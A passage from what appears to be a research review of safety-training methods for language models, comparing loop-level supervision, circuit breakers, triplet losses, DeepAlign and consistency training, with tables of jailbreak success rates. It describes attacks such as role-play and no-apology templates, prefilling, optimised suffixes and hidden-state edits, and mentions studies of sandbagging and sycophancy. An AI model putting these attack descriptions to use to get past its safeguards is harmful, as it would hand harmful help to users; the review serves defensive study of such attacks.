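| 16 | 0.031 | 0.023 | +0.568 | +0.531 |
| 32 | 0.031 | 0.019 | +0.570 | +0.532 |

Random-loop training kept harmful compliance at or below 0.040 at every depth. With final-loop training it was 0.194 at four loops, about six times the full-depth rate. (At one and two loops most of the final-loop model's answers failed the text filter, so those figures mean little.)

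The results for random-loop training were less favourable on the refusal gap, which was larger after final-loop training at every depth from four loops upwards. At one loop, the random-loop model had almost no gap. Since 96% of its answers to harmful prompts were coherent and almost none of them gave harmful help, it was apparently refusing nearly everything, including harmless requests. So the low compliance carried over to a second model family, but the better separation of harmful from harmless requests did not.

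A refusal shortcut at the shallowest depth would produce this result. Ouro-1.4B did better, with a gap of about 0.4, but that doesn't show what it had learned to use. Azizi and colleagues removed the refusal direction only from the released models. Repeating the removal on the retrained models would show whether random-loop training had moved the same direction to an earlier loop.

### Reduced depth and jailbreaks are separate problems

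Fewer loops make ordinary jailbreaks more effective. In one jailbreak, the user asks the model to write as a character without morals. On Ouro-2.6B-Thinking at full depth, this template raised harmful compliance from 0.080 to 0.717. With one loop, harmful compliance was 0.447 without the template and 0.830 with it.

If random-loop training made the model's recognition of harm more robust, it should also help against such templates. Azizi and colleagues tested this on Ouro-1.4B with two templates absent from the training data. One forbids the model to open with an apology or words like "cannot", and the other uses the immoral character. An appendix reports harmful compliance at full depth and at the worst depth.

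| Template and depth | Released model | Final-loop loss | Random-loop loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No apologies, full depth | 0.146 | 0.064 | 0.082 |
| No apologies, worst depth | 0.354 | 0.064 | 0.082 |
| Immoral character, full depth | 0.701 | 0.113 | 0.233 |
| Immoral character, worst depth | 0.721 | 0.155 | 0.233 |

Random-loop and final-loop training both helped a great deal, but the final-loop model had lower compliance in each of these comparisons. For the immoral character, part of its advantage came from refusing more in general. It refused 53.8% of harmless prompts at full depth, compared with 37.6% for the random-loop model, and its refusal gap was slightly smaller (+0.328 against +0.368). For the other template, the final-loop model had the larger gap (+0.719 against +0.662).

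Random-loop training made the model more robust to reduced depth than final-loop training did, but not more robust to jailbreak prompts. The comparison used one training run per method and at most 100 harmful prompts per condition, so the small differences may be noise. A possible reason for the larger ones is that random-loop training applies only a quarter of its examples to the last loop, so the full-depth model gets less direct training in refusal.

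#### Stronger attacks on the same models

*Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* tested Ouro with three automated attacks, which search for a jailbreak instead of using a fixed template. The researchers built attacks against each of the four loops and tried every attack at every loop. On plain harmful requests, the released Ouro-1.4B gave harmful answers about as often at one loop (25.9%) as at four (24.4%). Under attack, the share of harmful answers rose from 29.9% at one loop to 61.1% at four.

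More loops therefore reduced harmful answers in the tests by Azizi and colleagues and increased them under automated attack. These results are compatible because an automated attack works only if the model can follow elaborate instructions and then give a substantial answer, and a one-loop model often fails at both. The classifier in this study also ignored very short or vague answers, and the researchers did not filter out broken text.

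They then compared several training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour the better of two answers, and LoopDPO averages the DPO loss over all four loops. SafeBridge, their own method, supervises loops 2 to 4. It gives each of these loops a few parameters of its own, passes a copy of the loop-2 hidden state to later loops, and uses labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe.

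| Attack success on Ouro-1.4B | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 29.9% | 48.9% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
| DPO, final loop only | 19.2% | 2.7% | 26.9% | 35.4% |
| LoopDPO, all loops | 19.8% | 3.2% | 26.0% | 38.6% |
| SafeBridge | 12.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.2% |

Supervising every loop made little difference by itself. The average success rate across all attacks was 21.06% with DPO and 21.89% with LoopDPO, and the two were again almost equal on the 2.6-billion-parameter model. LoopDPO applies supervision in much the same places as the random-loop loss, but it rewards different things. In 44% of its training pairs both answers were unsafe, so it often trained the model to prefer one unsafe answer over another.

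SafeBridge lowered average attack success to 4.56%. Its components seem to depend on each other. On one benchmark, removing the loss based on safety labels raised attack success from 4.40% to 20.83%, and removing the separate parameters for each loop raised it to 15.35%. A different method that used safety labels only at the last loop still had an average attack success of 20.85%.

The low rates at loop 2 came with frequent refusals of safe prompts. At that depth, SafeBridge refused 51.6% of a set of safe but alarming-sounding prompts and DPO refused 63.2%, compared with 7.6% for the released model. SafeBridge's 4.2% rate at loop 4 is more impressive because it refused only 6.0% of the safe prompts there.

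Loop 1 is the only depth that SafeBridge did not supervise, and therefore gives the best evidence of whether safety spreads to unsupervised depths. Attack success there fell from 29.9% to 12.1%, so some of the benefit spread through the shared weights. But much of the protection was confined to the supervised loops, where at most 0.3% of answers to plain harmful requests were harmful, compared with 15.0% at loop 1.

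### Do these results apply to ordinary transformers?

In a recurrent-depth model, every loss trains the same block, so learning to refuse after one loop also changes the next three loops. In an ordinary transformer, a loss at an intermediate layer does not train the layers above it, so supervision at one depth should spread less. But an ordinary transformer already has separate weights at each depth, which SafeBridge had to add.

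As a control, Azizi and colleagues removed layers from ordinary models and found that refusal was among the last abilities the models lost. With two of its 28 layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 62.5% of its mathematics accuracy and 89.4% of its refusal gap. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct also lost more of its mathematics accuracy than of its refusal gap when one layer was removed. For both models, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

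This control works only over a small range of depths, because ordinary models quickly lose coherence when layers are removed. Qwen3-1.7B produced coherent answers to only 35% of harmful prompts after losing two layers, whereas Ouro-1.4B-Thinking did so for 99% at half its usual computation. An ordinary model's output head is also trained on last-layer hidden states, so the results after removing layers depend on how well the head handles unfamiliar inputs and on what the model has computed.

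Some evidence suggests that ordinary transformers also recognise harm in earlier layers and form refusals in later ones. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that post-training strengthens the refusal signals that feed-forward networks write, mostly in late layers, but doesn't consistently make harm easier to decode. An ordinary model that could still answer fluently from a middle layer might therefore lose its refusals too. To test this, researchers would first have to train the model to produce answers from its middle layers.

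#### Exits on a frozen model

Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, attacked models with such exits. They froze Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B and added exits after layers 15, 18 and 21. Each exit had one extra transformer block, trained to reproduce the full model's next-token predictions on general text. The attack optimised a suffix for each of 100 harmful requests, 50 from HarmBench and 50 from AdvBench.

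| Exit | Llama-2-7B, attack success (HarmBench / AdvBench) | Llama-3-8B, attack success (HarmBench / AdvBench) | Llama-3-8B, common-sense accuracy (HellaSwag) | Llama-3-8B, knowledge accuracy (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15 | 36% / 46% | 4% / 2% | 51.9% | 31.0% |
| Layer 18 | not compared here | 12% / 0% | 58.1% | 61.4% |
| Layer 21 | not compared here | 12% / 12% | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| Full model | 44% / 54% | 28% / 28% | 79.2% | 62.1% |

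The shallowest exit resisted the attack better than the full model in both cases, though only slightly in Llama-2. It was also less capable. In Llama-3, the layer-15 exit scored 31.0% on a four-choice knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. It may have resisted harmful instructions partly because it was worse at following instructions in general.

Low capability can't fully explain the lower attack success rates. The layer-18 exit matched the full model on the knowledge test, yet attacks on it succeeded far less often. In Llama-2, the weakest exit was still easy to attack. With 50 requests per benchmark, each success changes a rate by two percentage points, so the large gap between exit 15 and the full Llama-3 model is more reliable than the differences between neighbouring exits.

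None of this shows that early exits recognise harmful requests better. Najmuldeen and Mousavi did not measure how often each exit refused harmful requests without an attack, or how often it refused harmless ones. They also gave the exits no safety training of their own, so the results are a baseline for how exits at different depths behave without that training, and don't test the effect of supervision.

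#### Training on intermediate layers of an image encoder

Researchers have applied safety training to intermediate layers in vision-language models, which have separate weights at each depth. Such a model passes an image through an encoder, converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can read, and adds the user's text. LLaVA-1.5 uses the output of the encoder's second-to-last layer. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) instead used the output of earlier encoder layers and paired harmless images with harmful requests. The model then often answered the same requests it normally refused.

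Their remedy was reinforcement learning with a reward model that scores safe answers higher. During training, the language model received the image as represented at encoder layer $l$ and learned to refuse when given those features. The encoder stayed frozen, so the features did not change, and this is not an auxiliary loss in the usual sense.

Averaged over exits from all encoder layers, attack success fell on each of three test sets:

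| Test requests | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests, each with 10 images | 64.6% | 38.0% |
| Held-out requests from the same collection as the training data | 50.6% | 10.5% |
| AdvBench requests with everyday photographs | 62.7% | 42.4% |

The largest improvement was on the requests most like those in training. On the first test set, supervised fine-tuning only reduced attack success to 55.1%, and three human raters confirmed the benefit of reinforcement learning. Refusals of safe prompts did not increase (4.7% before, 4.0% after), and accuracy on ordinary questions about images stayed near 48%.

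Some of the safer answers were not refusals. Asked for bomb-making instructions with the image taken from layer 9, the trained model replied that it wasn't sure what the user was asking. That counts as safe, but it is little evidence that the model recognised the harm. With images taken from the first eight layers, the model answered only about a quarter of ordinary image questions correctly, both before and after training, so safety at those layers has little practical value.

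Bachu and colleagues trained for one encoder layer at a time, and their theoretical guarantee of improvement applies only to the layer used in training. They suspected that training on all layers at once could weaken safety at individual layers and make the model less useful, and they left that experiment for later work. Training on all layers at once would be the closest equivalent to random-loop training in a model without shared weights.

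## Do losses placed directly on hidden states resist jailbreaks?

Random-loop training and LoopDPO apply their losses to a model's answers, including any read out early. A loss can also act directly on the hidden states. The best-known loss of this kind, representation rerouting, made two chat models much harder to jailbreak in 2024. Later attacks often got past it, and the retrained models refused many more harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Two newer methods, which specify how harmful and harmless hidden states should differ, have held up better, though mainly in tests by their own developers.

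### How representation rerouting works

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argued that refusal training leaves intact the hidden states that produce a harmful answer, so any attack that gets past the refusal can still reach them. Many prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, but the model should need similar hidden states each time it writes that answer. If training disrupts those states, the defence shouldn't depend on which jailbreak the attacker chose. They call this disruption a circuit breaker and produce it with a training method called rerouting.

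The training data consist of a circuit breaker set and a retain set. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests with harmful answers, written by a model without safety restrictions. Zou and colleagues removed examples that closely resembled their test requests. A model that already refuses well, such as Llama-3, may not enter the relevant states when it reads a harmful request, so for such models they deleted the request from some examples and kept only the harmful answer. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, prompts that test for exaggerated refusal and, for Llama-3, examples of correct refusals.

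At each training step, the method compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. With $h$ for the new hidden state, $h^{\text{orig}}$ for the original one, $x_s$ for a text from the circuit breaker set and $x_r$ for one from the retain set, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h(x_s),\, h^{\text{orig}}(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \lVert h(x_r) - h^{\text{orig}}(x_r) \rVert .$$

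The rerouting loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ falls as hidden states on harmful text turn away from their original direction, and reaches zero once they are at right angles to it. The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ penalises any movement on harmless text. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r .$$

For Llama-3, $\alpha$ was 10, so the rerouting weight fell from near 10 to 5 while the retain weight rose from near 0 to 5. Training therefore starts by disrupting the harmful states and gradually puts more weight on preserving the harmless ones. Even with equal weights at the end, the two losses can have different influence, because the rerouting loss can't exceed 1 and the retain loss has no upper limit.

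Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 of 32-layer models, on the tokens of both the request and the answer. They trained low-rank adapters in layers 0 to 20 and left the later layers unchanged. Training ran for 150 steps and took 20 minutes on one GPU.

A probe loss adds a signal that later layers can leave unused, but rerouting changes the direction of the whole hidden state, which is their input. On harmful text, that input is unlike any from their original training, and the model's answer often turns into nonsense.

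The rerouting loss also doesn't specify a target for the harmful states, whereas activation consistency training pulls the hidden states on a jailbreak towards those on the plain request. Zou and colleagues tried pushing harmful states towards one fixed random direction, but the training did not converge. They suggested the refusal direction as a possible target for later work.

### The 2024 results

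The table shows attack success rates on requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. AutoDAN, TAP-Transfer and PAIR are automated methods for writing jailbreaks. The adversarially trained Mistral had learned to resist optimised suffixes.

| Attack | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, adversarially trained | Mistral-7B, rerouting | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, rerouting |
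|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| TAP-Transfer | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Optimised suffix | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Translation into six languages | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
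| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimised input vectors | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Changes to hidden states | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The adversarially trained Mistral resisted the attack it was trained against slightly better than the rerouted model did, but prefilling still worked on it almost half the time. The rerouted model had no comparable weakness, although its training included none of these attacks.

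Rerouting seemed to make the models only slightly less useful. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, Mistral's score fell from 7.60 to 7.53 with rerouting and to 6.00 with adversarial training. Llama-3's fell from 8.05 to 8.00 with rerouting. After rerouting, Mistral refused 3.4% of 500 harmless requests from real users, up from 2.0%, and Llama-3 refused 6.2%, up from 2.2%. The adversarially trained Mistral refused 10.6%.

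Zou and colleagues also released Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling hidden states. Every attack in the table failed against it except optimised input vectors, which succeeded 7.9% of the time. These results are weak evidence about rerouting alone, because Cygnet also uses other methods.

### Later tests of circuit breakers

The first re-evaluation, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024), assumed an attacker who has the model's weights and can feed it arbitrary vectors in place of words. Schwinn and Geisler improved the attack on input vectors without tuning it to the defence, which raised its success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama-3. When they also sampled up to 20 answers per request and counted any harmful one as a success, the rate reached 100% on both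 models.

The same attack reached a 100% success rate on three models without circuit breakers, so this weakness is not specific to rerouting. Schwinn and Geisler consider the threat unrealistic for models kept on a company's own servers, but it is relevant to any model with public weights. Most importantly, the original evaluation found strong resistance because its version of the attack was weak.

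Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, repeated this kind of test on Llama-3 with six attack settings and two judge models, keeping the most harmful result for each of 41 requests. The attack succeeded against circuit breakers on 90% of requests according to the HarmBench judge, but on 29% according to StrongREJECT, which scores how harmful the whole answer is. The researchers think the HarmBench judge relies too much on the opening of an answer, and it did flag some answers that began harmfully and then became incoherent.

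This matters for the 100% result, which also came from the HarmBench judge. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 random answers by hand, though, and found only one that the judge had wrongly called harmful. So circuit breakers clearly fail against this threat, but an attacker may get less usable help than the success rate suggests.

Attacks through ordinary text are a more practical test. The DeepAlign paper, which introduces a later method for training hidden states, reports six attacks on Llama-3 using 520 requests from AdvBench.

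| Attack | What the attacker needs | Original Llama-3-8B | With rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request hidden in a coding task | Ability to send prompts | 89.8% | 45.2% |
| Request in disguised pieces | Ability to send prompts | 93.7% | 0.0% |
| Conversation in cipher | Ability to send prompts | 16.5% | 0.0% |
| Optimised suffix | Model weights | 30.2% | 1.7% |
| Long optimised prompt | Model weights | 94.6% | 81.0% |
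| Changes to hidden states | Control of the running model | 66.9% | 59.2% |

Rerouting stopped three of the six attacks almost completely, as in 2024. Attacks that change hidden states succeeded 8.7% of the time in the original evaluation, but this newer version succeeded 59.2% of the time. The coding result is the most worrying because that attack requires no access to the weights. These tests also used the HarmBench judge, so some of the successes may be answers that broke down later.

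The same developers found a much higher rate of over-refusal than the 2024 figures showed. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, rerouting raised Llama-3's refusal rate from 11.9% to 53.7%. On a Llama-2 model they retrained with the published code, the rate rose from 17.1% to 31.1%. They counted irrelevant replies as refusals, which is appropriate because rerouting often produces nonsense. The 2024 figures came from everyday conversations, in which few prompts contain alarming words.

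### What rerouting changes inside

Zou and colleagues gave Llama-3 with circuit breakers the start of a harmful answer and compared its hidden states with the original model's. At layer 5, before the first supervised layer, they differed little. From layer 10 onwards, they began to diverge sharply while the model was still reading the prefilled text. With another prompt, they diverged only after the model had started writing. The circuit breaker therefore responds to harmful text as it appears and doesn't depend entirely on a decision at the end of the prompt.

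The hidden states often became much longer too, although neither loss rewards length on harmful text. This may be a sign that training covers up the original content without removing it. Suppose training leaves the original state $h$ in place and adds a vector $v$ at right angles to it. Then

$$\cos(h,\, h+v) = \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h \rVert^2 + \lVert v \rVert^2}} .$$

If $v$ is ten times as long as $h$, the cosine is about 0.10. The loss has fallen by 90%, but everything in $h$ is still there. Transformer layers rescale a hidden state before processing it, so the next layer receives the original content at about a tenth of its strength. The measured lengths are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

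#### A gate in front of the capability

An experiment on a different kind of model also suggests that the capability survives. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, studied models trained to answer multiple-choice questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. They added rerouting to disrupt the hidden states that arise without the password. With the password, the rerouted model's accuracy stayed within 0.04 of the original ceiling. Removing the rerouting adapter restored the plain password lock. They conclude that rerouting had restricted access to the capability without destroying it.

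Removing an adapter always restores the underlying weights, so that part of the result is nearly guaranteed. The high accuracy with the password is more informative, because it shows the capability was still available while the adapter was active. The gate was also hard to open, since fixed edits to the hidden states recovered none of the rerouted model's lost accuracy, compared with 99% for the plain lock.

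The experiment used school science questions and a password, not harmful requests and jailbreaks, so the comparison is indirect. If rerouted chat models work the same way, their knowledge of how to do harm is intact, and an attacker needs only an input that doesn't trigger the circuit breaker. The high attack success rates in later tests would then be unsurprising.

#### How much a probe achieves without retraining

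Zou and colleagues also tried leaving the model unchanged and stopping the answer whenever a probe classified one of its tokens as harmful. They trained the probes on the same two datasets and set the threshold so that the probed model refused about as many harmless requests as the rerouted one.

| Average attack success over five settings | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.6% | 32.6% |
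| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Small nonlinear probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Rerouting | 11.2% | 3.1% |

The nonlinear probe achieved 96% of rerouting's reduction in Mistral and 87% in Llama-3. On optimised input vectors in Mistral, it did slightly better than rerouting (13.0% versus 15.7%). The comparison somewhat favours the probes because no attacker tried to evade them.

The original hidden states evidently contained much of the information that rerouting needs, even during successful jailbreaks. The training seems mainly to make the model act on that information, so that harmful text now disrupts the computation. This fits the earlier suggestion that the link between the signal of harm and the model's behaviour needs more strengthening than the signal itself.

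### Training harmful and harmless states apart

Simko and colleagues point out that the rerouting loss doesn't require new harmful states to differ from harmless ones or to resemble one another. Without the first requirement, a harmful state could leave its original direction and end up among the harmless states. An earlier method, RepBend, adds only the second requirement.

Their own loss includes both. Let $h_i$ and $h'_i$ be the original and new hidden states on a harmful example, $h_j$ and $h'_j$ those on a harmless one, and $\bar h'$ the average of the new harmful states in the batch. With a distance $d$ and margins $m_h$ and $m_b$, the two main terms are

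$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0,\ d(h'_i, \bar h') - d(h'_i, h_i) + m_h\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} = \max\big(0,\ d(h_j, h'_j) - d(h'_j, \bar h') + m_b\big).$$

The harmful term reaches zero when a harmful state is closer to the harmful average than to its original, by at least the margin. The harmless term reaches zero when a harmless state is closer to its original than to the harmful average. Both terms compare three states, hence the name triplet loss. A third term keeps the model's next-token predictions on harmless text close to the original ones. The losses use hidden states from full prompt-answer pairs, with 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless examples.

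A safety-trained model refuses most plain requests, so its hidden states on those requests may not resemble the ones a successful jailbreak produces. In a second version of the method, Simko and colleagues insert a small attack module at a random layer, train it to make the model answer harmfully, and use the resulting hidden states as harder harmful examples. This version borrows from latent adversarial training, in which a model learns to behave safely while its hidden states are deliberately perturbed. The version with the attack module takes up to 12 hours on one GPU.

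The tests on Llama-3-8B compared both versions with rerouting and RepBend. Each attack column gives the rate according to the HarmBench judge, then the StrongREJECT judge.

| Defence | Newer suffix attack | Optimised input vectors | School mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% / 40.0% | 100% / 90.2% | 75.4% |
| Rerouting | 13.8% / 3.8% | 90.2% / 29.3% | 75.4% |
| RepBend | 11.3% / 6.3% | 73.2% / 39.0% | 49.1% |
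| Triplet loss | 0.0% / 0.0% | 65.9% / 12.2% | 74.3% |
| Triplet loss with attack module | 3.8% / 2.5% | 75.6% / 4.9% | 74.9% |

Both versions improved on rerouting and preserved the model's mathematical ability. The paper's main claims are that the success rate falls from 14% to 0% for suffix attacks and from 29% to 5% for attacks on input vectors. These figures come from different judges and different versions of the method. Attacks succeeded on two of the 41 requests (4.9%) against one version and five (12.2%) against the other, so it's not clear that the attack module helps. When scored by the HarmBench judge, attacks on input vectors still succeeded at least 65% of the time. Attacks succeeded more often on Mistral than on Llama-3, though less often than against rerouting.

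The results also varied with the attack settings. With one setting, the attack succeeded on 20% of requests against RepBend and 2% against circuit breakers. With another, it succeeded on 2% and 12%, respectively. A comparison using only one setting could therefore have favoured either defence.

#### Does the effect survive a change of form?

Simko and colleagues then measured whether each defence moves the hidden states on altered harmful text as far as those on the original text. They took 159 harmful requests with their answers, randomly changed the capitalisation and translated them into five languages. For each example $i$ they kept the altered version $a$ that the defence moved least in proportion:

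$$\text{MMDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{a}\ \frac{d(h'_a,\, h_a)}{d(h'_i,\, h_i)} .$$

A ratio near 1 means the defence affects altered text about as strongly as it affects the original. Measured by cosine distance, the ratio was 0.49 for circuit breakers, 0.64 for RepBend and 0.70 for the triplet loss with the attack module.

This is close to the rewording test for a harm representation, and rerouting does worst on it. In its worst case, a new language or unusual capitalisation halves the circuit breaker's effect. But the measure includes no harmless examples, so a defence that disturbed every text equally would get a perfect score. It also measures how far the hidden states move, not whether that movement stops a harmful answer.

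Comparing partial versions of the loss suggests that most of the improvement comes from pulling harmful states together, which helped consistently. Pushing harmless states away from them helped against suffixes but not against input vectors, and made little difference overall. A version without either requirement behaved much like circuit breakers. These results slightly weaken the case that the method teaches the model to recognise harm, because explicit separation is the part of the loss that most resembles recognition. A single shared state for all harmful requests could equally be a refusal trigger.

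### Keeping harm visible as the answer proceeds

DeepAlign builds on a finding in *Bleeding Pathways* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, NDSS 2026) that the hidden states of harmful and safe answers become harder to tell apart as the answer gets longer. The model therefore has to decide early whether to comply, when a disguised request may not yet look harmful.

Disguising a request with a jailbreak also makes its harmfulness harder to detect in the hidden states before the answer begins. In Llama-3, probes on the last prompt token separated plain harmful requests from harmless counterparts almost perfectly, but accuracy fell to around 80% when the same jailbreak wrapped both kinds of request. If only the harmful requests had been wrapped, a probe could have succeeded by detecting the jailbreak.

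The training text resembles the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues, but after the harmful opening it switches to a helpful answer to a harmless version of the request instead of a refusal. A second difference is that the loss applies to hidden states rather than output tokens.

Let $H$ be the hidden states of the model in training on this mixed text and $H^{\text{harm}}$ those of the original model on the same text. $H^{\text{safe}}$ comes from the original model when it reads the harmless request with its answer. The loss is

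$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \cos\big(H_{\text{end}},\ H^{\text{safe}}_{\text{end}} - H^{\text{harm}}_{\text{end}}\big) - \beta \cos\big(H_{\text{cont}},\ H^{\text{safe}}_{\text{cont}} - H^{\text{harm}}_{\text{cont}}\big),$$

where "end" covers the last few tokens before the switch and "cont" covers the safe continuation. The difference $H^{\text{safe}} - H^{\text{harm}}$ points away from the harmful states and towards the safe ones. The loss leaves earlier harmful tokens alone, so that the model can still tell from them that the answer has become harmful. A retain loss keeps the hidden states on harmless answers near their original directions.

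DeepAlign hardly supervises intermediate layers. It reads hidden states after the last of the model's 32 layers and updates only layers 21 to 30. Its developers avoided earlier layers because harm is less distinct there, and because removing harmful information too soon would leave later layers without it during training. Rerouting, in contrast, changes layers 0 to 20. DeepAlign's results therefore support training hidden states in the middle of an answer, but they aren't evidence for supervising early layers.

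DeepAlign did at least as well as circuit breakers on all six attacks that its developers ran against both. On Llama-3, three of the attacks never succeeded against DeepAlign. Optimised suffixes succeeded 0.8% of the time, changes to hidden states 7.9%, and long optimised prompts 6.0%, compared with 81.0% for the long prompts against circuit breakers. When the developers adapted the long-prompt attack to the layers DeepAlign had trained, it still succeeded on no more than 7% of 100 requests.

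DeepAlign also avoided the rise in over-refusal. After training, Llama-3 refused 10.1% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, slightly fewer than before. Zhang and colleagues report that ordinary task performance fell by less than 1%. About 0.5% of responses contained nonsensical tokens, possibly because the difference between two hidden states isn't necessarily a meaningful state.

Without the retain loss, all three attacks in a follow-up test failed completely, but the model produced only nonsense and won none of its comparisons on a general helpfulness test.

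### Recognition of harm or a learned trigger?

An experiment by Zou and colleagues gives fairly direct evidence about what rerouting learns. They trained a separate circuit breaker on each of six categories of harm and tested each one on all six. Protection was strong within the training category, but in other categories it depended largely on how similar they were to the training category. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities carried over better than training on cybercrime. If rerouting had learned to recognise harm in general, protection should have transferred more evenly, so it seems to have learned which kinds of text to disrupt.

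The over-refusal results support the same conclusion. The retain set included prompts designed to prevent exaggerated refusals, yet Llama-3 refused more than half of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench. Its circuit breaker evidently responds to features shared by dangerous text and text that only sounds dangerous.

Rerouting also works outside ordinary chat. In a model that also reads images, it cut the success rate of attacks using altered images from 91.0% to 14.3%. In an AI agent that attackers forced to begin a harmful action, it cut compliance from 82% to 14%. But Zou and colleagues added matching examples of harmful image conversations and harmful agent actions to the training data, so these results don't show that rerouting transfers from one setting to another.

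Rerouting is still broader than the refusal shortcuts found in guard models. It interrupts harmful answers already under way, and prefilling, which defeats a simple opening refusal, rarely worked against it in the original tests. Rerouting is best described as a trigger that harmful-looking content sets off.

The case for recognition is stronger for DeepAlign, mainly because its developers varied only the target of the loss in training.

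| Target for hidden states in Llama-3-8B | Request hidden in a coding task | Changes to hidden states | Long optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards a safe answer and away from harm (DeepAlign) | 0.0% | 7.9% | 2% |
| Towards a safe answer only | 53.5% | 8.8% | 92% |
| Away from harm only | 13.3% | 72.1% | 80% |
| Towards a refusal and away from harm | 0.0% | 63.1% | 76% |

The rerouting version, which aims to move hidden states away from harm, was about as vulnerable to the last two attacks as circuit breakers were. The version trained towards refusal stopped the coding attack completely, so a test with that attack alone would have found no difference from DeepAlign. But changes to hidden states, which can suppress a refusal signal, defeated it 63.1% of the time. Training towards refusal apparently made the model depend on something an attacker can switch off, much more than training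 towards relevant safe answers did.

After DeepAlign training, probes on layers above 20 also separated harmful from harmless answers better at later tokens. This is weak evidence by itself because the loss trains this kind of separation. Together with the target comparison and the low over-refusal, though, it suggests that the model continues to detect harm as it writes. The probe test used answers generated by the original model. The developers also ran all of these experiments themselves, and circuit breakers, too, looked robust until others attacked them.

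## Does supervising activations work better than supervising outputs?

Circuit breakers and DeepAlign differ from ordinary safety training in their data and targets as well as in where the loss applies, so we can't tell from their results what supervising hidden states adds by itself. A cleaner test trains copies of one model on the same examples and changes only where the loss applies. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran such a test in October 2025 and found that supervising outputs worked much better against jailbreaks. In 2026 another group got the opposite result on reasoning models.

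### The same prompt pairs with two different losses

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used pairs of prompts in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. The clean prompt is a plain question or request. The wrapped prompt adds text to the clean one that is meant to change the answer, such as a jailbreak or a hint that the user prefers a wrong option. The hint tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

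Both methods train the model to treat the wrapped prompt as it already treats the clean one, so nobody has to write new answers. The jailbreak training data included only pairs where the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

Output consistency training first records the original model's answer $y$ to the clean prompt, then trains the model to give that answer to the wrapped prompt. With $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities of the model in training,

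$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = -\sum_i \ln \pi_\theta(y_i \mid p_{\text{wrap}},\, y_{<i}).$$

Activation consistency training ignores the answer and compares hidden states while the model reads the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} = \frac{1}{L\,|S|} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{t \in S} \big\lVert h_{l,t}(p_{\text{wrap}}) - h^{\text{orig}}_{l,t}(p_{\text{clean}}) \big\rVert^2 .$$

$S$ is the longest sequence of tokens that both prompts end with, and $h^{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's hidden state, which stays fixed. This is deep supervision, with a loss at every layer, but the target is a hidden state instead of a label. Unlike representation rerouting, it specifies what each hidden state should become.

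An experiment that involved no training motivated the second loss. Irpan and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on wrapped questions and replaced its hidden states with those from the clean versions, a technique called activation patching. The model avoided sycophancy 49% of the time without patching, 65% with patching only at layer 20, and 86% with patching at all layers. They attribute the remaining 14% to ordinary mistakes and to the model attending to the hint while generating its answer, after patching had stopped.

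Patching imposes a perfect match, though, which training only approximates.

### Equal on sycophancy, far apart on jailbreaks

The table shows the share of questions on which each model avoided sycophancy, and the attack success rate of jailbreaks on ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests.

| Model | Avoids sycophancy: original / activation / output | ClearHarm attack success: original / activation / output |
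|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 64.0% / 61.7% | 54.4% / 16.9% / 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 82.4% / 80.0% | 71.3% / 13.5% / 3.5% |
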